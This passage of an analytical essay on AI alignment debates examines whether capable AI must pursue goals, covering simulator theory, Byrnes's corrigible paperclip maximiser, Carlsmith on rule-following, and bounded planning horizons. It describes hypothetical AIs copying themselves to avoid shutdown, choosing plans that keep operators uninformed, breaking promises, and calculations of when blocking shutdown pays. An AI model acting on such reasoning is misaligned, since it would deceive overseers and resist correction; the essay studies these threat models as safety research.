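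The continuum view supports the case that pattern-completers can be competent, but somewhat weakens the case that they are safe. If understanding grows gradually out of memorising, then anything dangerous that comes with deep understanding will presumably grow too, and Shah expects the process to end in consequentialist plans. The view therefore supports only a period in which AIs are useful and not yet strongly goal-directed. Ngo was arguing only for such a period. He thought there was probably a lot of space between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world.

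### The network and its characters

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky how GPT-2 could be less consequentialist than a human, when it surely had the goal of imitating text and did so very consistently. Yudkowsky answered that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending apples (Alexander and Yudkowsky). He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, opened the produce door and blended the apples it found there, and did this in several different houses. As far as he knew, GPT-2 did nothing like that. He did think that the process that trained GPT-2 was a consequentialist system of a sort.

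A "simulator" account of language models, which alignment researchers began discussing in September 2022, extends this idea to models that write convincing people. It separates the network from the characters in the text. The network is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to both players in a chess match. It can write a scene in which a detective and a murderer each have plans, without sharing the goals of either, and stop producing both characters when the chapter ends. The network also needn't have a goal of its own, such as playing its roles well.

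The argument for this is that the network's guesses during prediction training never enter the training text, so they can't change the next word. No guess can earn a better score by making later text easier to predict or by keeping the training run going. An agent that cared about accurate prediction would try to do both when it could, but prediction training doesn't train the network to do either.

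The network still considers more than one word at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a network predicts a chess move better if it thinks about how the game will go on, and that training shapes its work on early words to be useful for later ones. It also says that prediction training might avoid power-seeking as a means to an end, but that a model can still pick up power-seeking as an end in itself from training texts that contain power-seeking agents.

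Alexander's own essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives another reason for caution, though he wrote it to rebut people who say that language models don't really think. He argues that you can't tell from a training objective what goes on inside the system it produces. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex. Researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking its position with helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, which nobody would have guessed from the phrase "next-token prediction". Evolution also produced monks who take vows of celibacy, and prediction training could similarly produce goals that have nothing to do with prediction. The simulator account gives a good reason to think that training would not push a network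 towards goals of its own, but it does not show that the network has none.

### Borrowed competence

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, says that if the network isn't searching for outcomes, its ability to plan comes from the people who wrote the text. Those people searched for ways to get what they wanted and wrote down what they did, and the network reproduces the results. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes prediction training as turning observations directly into behaviour. A network that sees an "a" come next learns to output an "a" in that context. Human imitation depends on wanting to imitate, which the network's does not. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and may avoid it if they despise the skateboarder.

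Byrnes attributes 99% of the competence of current language models to this borrowing, and illustrates it with figures he partly made up. A network with random settings might have a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. After prediction training the chance might be 0.1%, and after various kinds of RL 30%. On these figures, prediction training supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, or about 95%. But the rise from 0.1% to 30% would matter more to a user than this way of counting suggests. Byrnes says his estimate may stop holding as companies use more RL.

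He also thinks language models have mostly seemed nice because of where their competence comes from. They copy people, and people who are nice in writing are seldom setting up a betrayal. The copying is imperfect, because the training data includes a lot of fiction and a network may not generalise as a person would.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, 2026), Byrnes turns this into a dilemma. He sees only two ways an AI could do impressive things, by searching for actions that lead to what it wants or by imitating humans. If language models keep relying on imitation, he expects that they will never get far beyond human data and that a different kind of AI will eventually overtake them. If someone does get them far beyond it, he expects this to happen by adding the full power of consequentialism. Either way, he expects superintelligence to be ruthless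 unless someone invents a way to prevent that. His view is close to Yudkowsky's second premise, except that he exempts language models, but only as long as they stay near what humans already know.

To support the dilemma, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. For the models to do the same, something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and errors would accumulate if it kept whatever seemed right. Byrnes thinks only selection by consequences could prevent this, and that over the centuries it would erase the influence of the original human text.

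A commenter objected that humans invent things, so a good enough imitator of humans would too, and might keep human social instincts while doing it. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of mathematics), but cannot imitate the process that takes Joe from one to the other, at least for a subject outside its training data. The box doesn't prove this claim about what prediction can learn.

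In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that learning from human text doesn't limit a predictor to human ability. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. To predict what follows "8,633", a network must find the factors, which is much harder, and with large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do it. He also compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same mistakes. She has to know which mistakes the person would make, but she doesn't have to be prone to them herself.

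Several commenters accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but some thought Yudkowsky claimed more than he had shown. A task can reward an ability that no network ever acquires, and a fact about the task doesn't establish what kind of system the network is. Still, if he is right that prediction isn't capped at human ability, that helps Ngo's case for powerful systems without goals and weakens Byrnes's reason for expecting them to be nice. Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if networks that solved such an inhuman task ended up thinking the way humans do.

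### A better way to get paperclips

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a network with no goals at all could still produce something dangerous. The essay imagines one such network, a very capable text predictor that has no memory between runs and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it outputs a suggestion to buy them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it outputs a short program that prompts the predictor for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

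A helpful expert who knew that such predictors existed might well suggest the same thing, so the predictor needs no hidden motive to write it. But running the program creates an agent with a goal. Veedrac says the program might crash or place some annoying orders. In the worst case, the copies of the predictor detect that they are badly coordinated, write code to fix this, and keep improving the system around them until it escapes control.

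The first half of this story is easier to believe than the second. The program is only a few lines long, and writing it takes only ordinary knowledge of computers. The runaway improvement needs a predictor good enough to keep thousands of pieces of code working together, which Veedrac assumes without argument. In the ending Veedrac calls the true one, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac concedes that this would have been harder if the program's author had been an intelligent agent trying to get it run. The lack of goals therefore gives the owner some protection, if the owner reads and understands the output.

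### A story about a shutdown

Suppose a network trained only on prediction is given the opening of a story about Harbour, an AI that runs a container port. Harbour reads an email saying that engineers will switch it off at midnight, and the opening ends with the words "Harbour opened a terminal and typed".

Suppose that in 100 comparable stories the AI resists in 60, accepts its fate in 30, and does something else in 10. A good predictor will write the three kinds of ending in about those proportions. If we change the opening so that Harbour is old, proud of its work and fond of its replacement, perhaps only 10 endings in 100 will involve resistance. A network with a stake in its own survival would have no reason to favour Harbour's survival in one story and its death in the other. Like the blender that always gets to the apples, it would be more likely to steer both stories to the same ending.

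Training gave the network no such stake. If a human author had Harbour type "goodbye", training penalized the network for predicting a command to copy Harbour's files, however useful the copy would have been to a real AI. If the operators stop the program mid-sentence, the network loses nothing, because training never rewarded it for finishing.

But in 60 cases out of 100 the network still writes about an AI that resists, and after "typed" the most likely continuation may be a command that copies Harbour to another machine. This would be harmless in a book. But suppose someone connects the network to a real computer, with a small program that runs whatever Harbour types, adds the computer's response to the story, and asks the network to continue. The first command fails because the network made up the name of the other machine. The error message is now part of the story, and a believable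 Harbour would read it, look up the right name and try again.

The network is still only predicting text, but together with the small program and the computer it now forms a system that keeps heading for the same result when something blocks its way. Yudkowsky would have needed to see this behaviour from the blender. If Harbour's files include the network itself, the operators have until the copying finishes to stop it. After that, a second copy may be continuing the story elsewhere. Operators can't avoid the problem just by keeping away from science fiction, because telling a chatbot that it will be switched off at midnight also writes the opening of the same story, with the chatbot in Harbour's role.

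## Systems that follow rules

The obvious way to stop Harbour from copying itself to another machine is to give it a rule against doing so. A system that follows rules judges the type of action as well as its results. Ngo and Yudkowsky call this "deontological", after the ethical theories that hold some acts wrong however much good they would do. Such a system can still plan well, but it rejects some options even when they would advance its goals further.

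Following a rule is different from trying to bring about a world in which the rule gets followed. Suppose the operators tell an AI to shut down, and it expects to receive 1,000 more instructions if it stays on. An AI that aims to obey as many instructions as possible will disobey this one so that it can obey the other 1,000. An AI with a rule of obedience checks only whether it is obeying the current instruction, so it shuts down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction for lying in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An agent with a rule against lying may refuse to lie now even if it knows that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

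### Obedience and paperclips

In the first dialogue, Ngo claimed that something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky immediately replied that, if so, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient than they are. Ngo then said that "obedience" seemed just as plausible a rough goal for a mind as maximising paperclips. He expected that training an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience would make its obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct. People override that instinct fairly often, but he thought obedience of that strength would be a pretty good starting point.

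Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness. He was joking, since humans have no such instinct. Evolution selected our ancestors for fitness, but they came to want food, sex and status, which correlated with fitness at the time. Yudkowsky expects training to work in much the same way, so that rewarding obedience produces an AI that wants things correlated with obedience. Ngo said the correlate he had heard about most was doing whatever gets a high rating from the human.

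Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't understand genetic fitness, so it makes sense that evolution didn't make them pursue it directly. Carlsmith has since emphasized this difference between our ancestors and language models, which learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human text before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful. Later training can use those concepts, which makes obedience easier to instill than fitness was. It still might not work because, as Carlsmith grants, a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

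Under questioning, Ngo conceded that you can't just replace consequentialism with deontology. He said he only doubted that high-level consequentialist goals are more natural than high-level deontological ones. By the end of the session he called his original wording far too general, and said he had meant it to probe Yudkowsky's intuitions about which kinds of thinking are natural. The narrower claim is still enough for the reply to Yudkowsky, because an AI could have obedience as its overall aim and do as much consequentialist planning as its orders require.

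Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to train an AI to want paperclips than to train it to obey, even if training could instil exactly the desire its designers had in mind. He suggested starting their next discussion with this claim. When they met again on 8 September, Ngo guessed that another starting point would be more useful, and they discussed searching for outcomes instead. By then, the main reason Yudkowsky had given for his claim was about regulations.

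### A rule for every situation

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argues that a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can take complicated behaviour to achieve. When people don't trust a bureaucrat to pursue a goal honestly, they work out for themselves what the bureaucrat should do and write it down as rules. But a book of rules that worked would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", more than any human could manage. A general intelligence doesn't need such a book because it can look at the situation and search for an action that works.

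A rule book with a separate entry for every combination of observations grows quickly. If the right action for a housing official depends on 20 yes-or-no observations, such as whether the applicant has a job and whether the form is signed, the book needs 2<sup>20</sup> entries, or 1,048,576. With 30 observations, it needs more than a billion. The goal "house as many families as the budget allows" takes one line however many observations there are, because the official works out what to do in each case.

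Actual rule books are much shorter than this because one rule can fill in many entries. "Reject any unsigned form" fills in half of them, or 524,288. "Never take a bribe" applies to all 1,048,576 situations and is as short as the goal.

The argument is therefore effective against rules that replace planning, but much less so against rules that limit a planner. Nobody could write a list of instructions for designing a vaccine that would work whatever the laboratory found. A rule such as "Do not stop your operators from switching you off" lets the planner design the vaccine and only removes some of its options. Something still has to judge which actions count as stopping the operators, and a clever planner will come up with actions that nobody foresaw. But a planner that can predict how its actions will affect its operators has already done much of what that judgment requires.

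Ngo agreed with what Yudkowsky said about complexity. On 8 September he asked what makes it hard to train a search process with blind spots, or with "deontological overrides". Yudkowsky replied with his point that a superintelligent maximiser misses no strategy that people can see, though he added that this might not be quite what Ngo was asking. His reply is a good answer about blind spots, but it doesn't address overrides, because an AI with an override sees the strategy and refuses it.

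Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the exchange, defended the bureaucrats. In a comment on 6 September he said that deontology is more about coordination than optimisation. He argued that people can predict an agent that keeps to rules much more easily than one that does whatever works best, so they want the people and machines around them to keep to rules. In return for that trust, they are happy to accept the "competence tax", the inefficiency that Yudkowsky pointed to. Ngo agreed that trust is a good reason to want agents that are deontological at some high level. Tallinn's point explains why developers would try to build rule-followers, which makes it more likely that somebody will, but it doesn't make the training any easier.

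### Honour and money

On 14 September, Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replies that either honour can be seen as helping the agent reach some outcome over time, or optimising for other final outcomes would not produce it.

Ngo took "you" to mean the agent, but Yudkowsky had meant an outside observer. Ngo therefore objected that people often don't experience their scruples as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said he would not have thought to credit anything short of a superintelligence with that much insight into itself, and that even he had no time to think about why more than 0.01% of his thoughts do anything.

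It matters whether an agent's honour depends on staying useful, even if the agent doesn't know why it has that honour. Suppose two merchants could each gain £100 by cheating a customer, but would lose £1,000 in future trade. Both deal honestly for thirty years, one because she does the sum each time and the other because she would be ashamed to cheat. On the day before they retire, there is no future trade to lose, so only the first merchant cheats. An observer could explain the second merchant's honour by its results, perhaps because honest families prospered and taught their children to be honest, but she doesn't consider those results when she decides.

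Yudkowsky's first possibility covers both merchants, so we can't use it to predict which one an AI will resemble. His second is about optimising for outcomes other than honesty, such as profit. But developers can also reward honesty itself, so honour need not arise as a by-product. Yudkowsky would presumably repeat that they will get a correlate of honesty instead, but that objection is about training, not about whether honour makes sense for a capable mind.

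He and Soares apply the last-day problem to AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what humans want but that humans could still shut down. Humanity offers to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would break the promise. Nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence, and they expect AIs to work so differently from humans that it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. They are right that the first merchant would be a terrible partner in this deal, but their prediction that the AI would be like her assumes that training failed to give it honour.

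### Two scores for each plan

Shah's summary of the debate included the idea of AIs that plan towards ends such as deference to a human user. Ngo wanted this reworded as systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, and not just certain outcomes. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah reports Yudkowsky's answer that people could certainly build such systems, but the additions this requires tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning, so the first AGI probably won't look like that. Yudkowsky corrected Shah's wording on two neighbouring points but not on this one.

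Byrnes sketched a design of this kind, a corrigible paperclip maximiser, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). The AI considers many plans and scores each one twice, once for how well it matches the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and once for how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". It then chooses the plan with the best combined score, perhaps a weighted average of the two.

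If the AI cared only that humans end up in control, rather than that they remain in control, it could seize power, run the world for fifty years and then hand it back. Byrnes argues that no ranking of final states can express "remain in control", because the concept covers what happens along the way. He compares it to "going to the football game", which includes the journey, the match and what people expect to happen afterwards. People use such concepts all the time, and he expects AIs to be able to as well.

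The weights can change which plan the AI chooses. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for human control, while plan B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.75, so the AI chooses B. If paperclips have a weight of 0.9 and control has 0.1, A gets 0.82 and B gets 0.63, so the AI chooses the plan that takes control away from people. The choice switches when the weight on paperclips passes about 0.73. An engineer could set the weights in a program written by hand, but in a trained network they would be whatever training produced.

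If the weights are right, the design improves on the indifferent AI that cuts the cable to its shutdown button because the cable is in the way. Cutting the cable or leaving a broken button unrepaired lowers the second score. Byrnes similarly argues that the AI would reject a plan to rewrite itself to be incorrigible or to build an incorrigible successor, because the plan would score very badly on human control. He admits that this argument doesn't cover an AI that does either by accident.

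### Plans that only look safe

A bigger difficulty is that the AI chooses plans by how well they match its concept of human control, which may differ from the control people would really have. Suppose plan C makes the AI the only source of the reports that its operators read. They still have a working button, but they never see a reason to press it. If the AI's concept is mostly about buttons and formal authority, C might score 0.99 for paperclips and 0.8 for control. With equal weights, C gets about 0.90 and beats plan B. A stricter formula doesn't help much. Multiplying the scores gives C 0.79 and B 0.54, and C also passes a rule that rejects every plan scoring below 0.8 on control.

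Stronger search makes this worse. Suppose the score is badly wrong for only one plan in a million. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these. An AI that considers ten million will find about ten, and any that wrongly score high on both paperclips and control are likely to end up at the top of its list. Yudkowsky describes the same problem in people when he remarks that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation.

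Byrnes says that how the AI should handle strange situations is an important, hard and open question. He suggests that it could notice when the ideas that make up a concept no longer fit together, and then rate the plan lower or ask a human. Plan C might trigger this check, because "the operators have a button" and "the operators know what is going on" usually go together. He also isn't certain that "the humans will remain in control" is exactly the right concept, and mentions "I'm being helpful" and "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended" as alternatives to try.

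A commenter told Byrnes that the proposal was far too abstract, and that if he thought it was coherent, he should write it in maths. The commenter said he should be able to invent a simple toy world and define "the humans remain in control" inside it, and added that MIRI had tried harder and more concretely and that Byrnes was probably underestimating the problem. Another commenter corrected Byrnes's suspicion that MIRI's attempts got stuck because they used only preferences over future states, pointing out that some of the papers scored whole histories. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't read one of those papers.

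The demand for mathematics is fair, but a definition is hard to write. A definition that only required the humans to have a working button at every step, with nothing physically stopping them from pressing it, would let Plan C pass. To rule it out, the definition must also require that the humans are well informed and that nobody is manipulating them, and nobody has a formula for that. Nobody has a formula for "cat" either, yet neural networks recognise cats very well. An AI might therefore learn the concept without a definition, but people couldn't prove in advance that the concept would hold up when a powerful search optimises against it.

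### The cost of keeping humans in control

Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. In the example with equal weights, the AI gives up a third of its paperclip score by choosing B over A. He regards this as a fact about the world, not a design flaw. An AI that wants humans to flourish is likewise at a disadvantage against one that is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories from rusting.

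He doesn't accept that the design makes an AI weak in general, because the AI can still invent things, debug its own code and carry out long plans without human help. People also care about things other than future results, and they have still invented rocket engines. This is a decent answer to the claim that rules weaken planning, since a rule that excludes some plans need not make the AI any worse at finding the rest. It is less comforting if a rival builds an AI without the rule, and Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act because he expects somebody to do that.

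Carlsmith adds that even if an agent with rules sometimes loses out in the ways that coherence theorems describe, training will push against the rules only in proportion to how much the agent loses by following them. For example, somebody who wants to succeed in life has more to gain from going to the gym or taking a class in public speaking than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

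Byrnes has since become more pessimistic. He added a note to the 2021 post saying that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AIs to act on preferences about the distant future, and that he joins Yudkowsky in criticising people who think we can build a powerful AI that never does. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), he tries to explain why humans aren't ruthless, even though he expects future AIs to be. He attributes the difference to a signal in the human brain that he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that approval. He thinks this is why deference and following norms feel natural to us. An AI trained without anything like it would have no such feeling, and would by default treat people as one more mechanism to manipulate.

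This is consistent with the 2021 design, since an AI that really scored plans on human control would still behave as he described. But he now thinks training is less likely to produce such an AI. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky, who claimed only that corrigibility is unnatural by default.

### Motives to refuse

Carlsmith starts from the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect current methods to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Such an AI would most want a world that people consider worthless, and if it were superintelligent, it could take over and create that world. Carlsmith accepts that strange drives are quite likely, and that optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would go very badly. But he thinks this matters mainly if people try to build what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that they would trust to run the future and that would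 not accept correction.

He wants people to build AIs that follow instructions safely. The most important motives for these AIs are to reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. An AI that refuses to take over can be safe even if it has quite odd views about what a good future looks like. He points out that perfect long-term values wouldn't provide this kind of safety, because an AI with such values would also have a reason to take over in order to make the future good. He suspects that corrigibility is best understood as a form of non-consequentialism, and that MIRI's approach was too narrow because it looked for a single consistent utility function.

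An AI that follows rules could still pursue ambitious goals on request. If its owner tells it to make a lot of money over ten years without breaking the law, it plans ten years ahead because the instruction requires it. It doesn't need to want the money for its own sake, just as a kind person can work hard to save a child without calculating the total number of children saved.

Carlsmith acknowledges that rules could fail in several ways. The AI might obey the letter of every rule and find another route to power, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an AI that won't lie might build a second one that lies on its behalf. Its concept of lying might also stop applying properly once it starts thinking about the world in new terms. Or the rule might have the wrong weight, as in Byrnes's design. Carlsmith argues that making a rule absolute isn't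 a solution, because the AI may become obsessed with it. If avoiding lies comes before everything else, a one-in-a-billion chance that a sentence counts as a lie is enough reason not to say it, even if saying it would save a life.

The first of these problems is more serious the more routes to power the AI has. If its rules block 99% of routes, an AI with ten routes will usually have none left, while an AI with a million will have about 10,000. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk assumes something close to the second case. He is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, whose developers can also block routes from outside with security and monitoring. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act is already near the second case.

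Carlsmith compares the AI to an image classifier to show that strange motives can be good enough. The classifier recognises cats in a somewhat inhuman way, and people can fool it with specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a human, but it is still reliable on most new photographs. Similarly, an AI might have a concept of "schmonesty" that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. These differences matter only if they lead to catastrophe in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets.

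The comparison works for ordinary photographs, which aren't taken to fool a classifier. A planner that searches millions of options for one that gets past "schmonesty" is more like a person altering pictures to fool the classifier. Carlsmith's case is therefore stronger for an AI that isn't looking very hard for a way around its rules, either because it cares about them or because it isn't very ambitious. He doesn't claim more than that for the strongest systems. He calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power "extremely dangerous", and wants any period in which people have to do so to be short.

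### Training rules and character

Developers now try to train such motives directly. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a long document about how Claude should act and why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to fixed rules but includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons. These limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote, so Claude must not help with an attack but doesn't have to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to a prohibition now even if doing so will predictably lead someone to retrain it to break the prohibition later. An AI trying to minimise its own violations would resist the retraining.

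Anthropic also asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, generally above its broader ethical views. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people correcting it. This is close to what Ngo meant by obedience as a high-level aim, except that Claude may decline an order.

Whether such training carries over to new situations depends partly on the method. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several methods on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents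 about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

The failure of direct training is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's remark about correlates, and it fits his view that corrigibility, unlike planning ability, won't carry over to new situations. The model learned how to act in one kind of case and didn't apply the lesson elsewhere, much as if it had learned one more rule. The success of the advice training is harder for him to explain, because something more general than the trained behaviour did carry over. It also gives Shah some support for thinking that an AI might learn the right lesson from harmless cases alone. But a near-zero rate on one test of fictional dilemmas is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape correction and a strong reason to take it.

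## Systems that plan only within a bounded task

A task-bounded planner searches for outcomes, but only within a limit. A program that plans a train journey to Vienna may compare thousands of routes and find one that no travel agent would have noticed, but nothing that happens after the traveller arrives affects a route's score. The limit can apply to time, memory, what the planner may do with its plans, or the situation it plans for. If a shutdown lies outside the limit, preventing it does not improve a plan's score, so defenders of these systems reject Yudkowsky's third premise.

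### The scientist that loses the thread

In the first dialogue, Ngo imagined an AI trained to do scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It would understand the data very well, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 did in long texts. Ngo thought long-term memory was a specific skill, and that an AI that never needed it in training might lack it but still reason powerfully over short periods. Such an AI could hardly carry out an escape plan that took a year to prepare.

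Yudkowsky already had something like this on his list of obvious precautions. He would cap the AI's attention window, which is how much earlier material it can consider, and raise the cap slowly and only as far as the task required. He didn't think the whole list would be enough to make a pivotal act safe. Ngo thought nobody would need to set the cap by hand, because an AI trained on tasks that don't reward a long attention span wouldn't develop one.

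Yudkowsky saw two problems. First, an AI with a limited window can still get information about the past from what it sees there. If it sees only today's page of a lab notebook but wrote that page yesterday, it has a memory. Second, a limit may hold in training and fail afterwards. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model that trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said that after seeing one factor of ten he wouldn't be surprised by another, and Ngo assumed that this would happen eventually too. If the same held for Ngo's scientist, training on four-day experiments could produce an AI that stays on a task for forty days or, after a second factor of ten, more than a year. Tokens in a window are not days of work, so the example is only a reason not to assume that the training length is an upper limit.

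### When blocking a shutdown pays

A short memory limits what an AI can do, but even an AI with a perfect memory could have a short horizon, meaning that it gives weight only to near-term outcomes when it chooses actions.

Suppose operators will switch an AI off after step 3 of its work. If the AI blocks the shutdown now, it loses 1 point but can earn 2 points for each step it completes after step 3. A planner that counts only the first three steps loses 1 point by blocking. A planner that counts ten steps also counts the 14 points from steps 4 to 10, so it gains 13 by blocking. Both planners may be equally good at finding ways to block the shutdown. The short horizon removes the motive to resist without reducing the ability, so resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from skill at planning.

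But the planner's horizon has to end no later than the shutdown. A planner that counts four steps gains 1 point by blocking it. If the shutdown is due after step 1 instead, it interrupts the three-step planner's task. If steps 2 and 3 also earn 2 points each, that planner gives up 1 point by blocking and saves 4. A bounded planner has no reason to resist being switched off when its work is done, but operators will often want to switch it off partway through, because something has gone wrong.

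A horizon that moves forward gives less protection than a fixed end. Suppose the three-step planner replans at every step, each time counting the current step and the next two. At step 2 it counts steps 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown after step 3 would now make it lose step 4, so it gains 1 by blocking the shutdown, whereas at step 1 it would have lost 1 by doing so. A planner that counts only the current step doesn't have this problem, because even at step 3 the loss from blocking would fall in the current step and the gain would come in later steps, which it doesn't count.

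Making the AI value later steps less is an even weaker safeguard. If it values each step at 90% of the one before and counts all future steps, the steps after the shutdown are worth about 14.6 points to it at the start. Blocking the shutdown remains worthwhile for the AI unless that 90% is lowered to below about 59%.

This argument assumes that the AI has the planning horizon its designers chose. Engineers can set the horizon to three steps in a hand-written planning program, but a trained network has whatever horizon training gave it. The example also does not address whether the AI would keep the shutdown button working, since a three-step planner will still cut the button's cable if the cable is in its way.

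### Plans for other people, and for other worlds

Ngo also suggested an AI that only writes down plans for people to look at, without carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how the AI chooses which plans to show. If it chooses whatever will in fact lead to the most paperclips, he saw no reason why having people carry out the plan should make it safer. Whether a superintelligence that designs nanomachines sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people retype them into an email, the laboratory makes the same molecules.

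That point is strong for DNA sequences, which people can copy without understanding. It is weaker for plans that people can follow step by step, because they can refuse a step that looks wrong. This protection depends on readers spotting bad steps, so it weakens as plans get harder to understand.

Ngo then described a more limited planner, which takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and works out how to get from one to the other. People might ask it how Constantinople could have held out in 1453. Answering may take brilliant planning, but none of that planning goes better if the AI stays switched on.

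Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner would be somewhat safer, but he doubted that rewarding an AI for solving imaginary problems would make it care only about imaginary problems, and he again compared training to natural selection. He added that a plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real ones. People could also describe the actual world to the planner and present it as hypothetical.

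Soares expected readers to object that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that it does, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous kind. A shell command is an instruction typed to a computer, so one line could send every plan straight to a machine that executes it.

This is a strong argument against relying on such a planner for long, since anyone who has a copy can add the line. It doesn't show that the planner would resist correction before someone adds it. Until then, the planner is like the network that wrote about Harbour, which became a problem when someone connected it to a real computer. In both cases, safety depends on the whole arrangement, which the people who run it can quickly change.

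### How much thought about the operators is too much?

This discussion led Ngo to propose that an AI might spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. He had been imagining a planner whose training keeps only the broad details of each plan, which leaves less room for tricks. He thought plans might have a cooperative component and an adversarial one, and that training could make the cooperative one much larger. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part.

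He called the 1% lethal and added that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought "if I did X, that would kill the operators". A percentage is a poor measure of this. An AI that thinks for 1,000 hours would spend ten hours on its operators at 1% and 36 seconds at 0.001%, and even 36 seconds could be enough for a fast machine.

Ngo then suggested a more useful measure, which was how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If modeling humans adds almost no reward, training would do little to teach the AI about them. Yudkowsky returned to his handaxe argument that humans can build nuclear power plants even though our ancestors gained nothing from them. Ngo thought this argument applied only because of the bottleneck in the human genome, and they soon moved on.

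Neither of them settled the matter, but Ngo's measure separates some tasks from others. When a person grades an AI's work, the AI can raise its score by learning what impresses that person. It can't do this when a computer checks its proofs. Yudkowsky had already made an exception for theorem provers. When asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default".

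### Bounded and open-ended training

In his notes of 25 September, Ngo listed three kinds of training he expected to contribute to AGI. The first was prediction of text, code, videos and so on. The second was RL on bounded tasks, probably with people judging the results. The third was open-ended RL, which rewards an AI for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to the third. He thought it was a long way off, because long-term feedback from the real world arrives slowly and sufficiently rich simulations would be hard to build. He expected AIs trained on bounded tasks to have changed the strategic situation by then.

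Ngo also mentioned iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of stronger AIs. Yudkowsky commented that he could agree with one reading of all this, but only because the tasks were bounded. He gave little or no credit to human feedback, and none to amplification, which he didn't expect to exist in time.

The shutdown example supports him on this. A person can rate an AI's work after a one-hour repair or after a year of running a company. Both ratings are human feedback, but in the second case the AI can earn a better rating by making sure it isn't shut down before the year ends. The two men agreed that bounded training is less dangerous, but disagreed about how much it could achieve and how long developers would stick to it.

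Yudkowsky didn't think the need for rich environments would hold developers back for long, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one, though he agreed that there were years left, "plural". Developers also have a commercial reason to lengthen the tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an AI without agency, notes that much research goes into longer planning horizons because they let AIs do more of the work that people do now. It adds that any plan for taking control of humanity would probably be complex and need a long horizon too.

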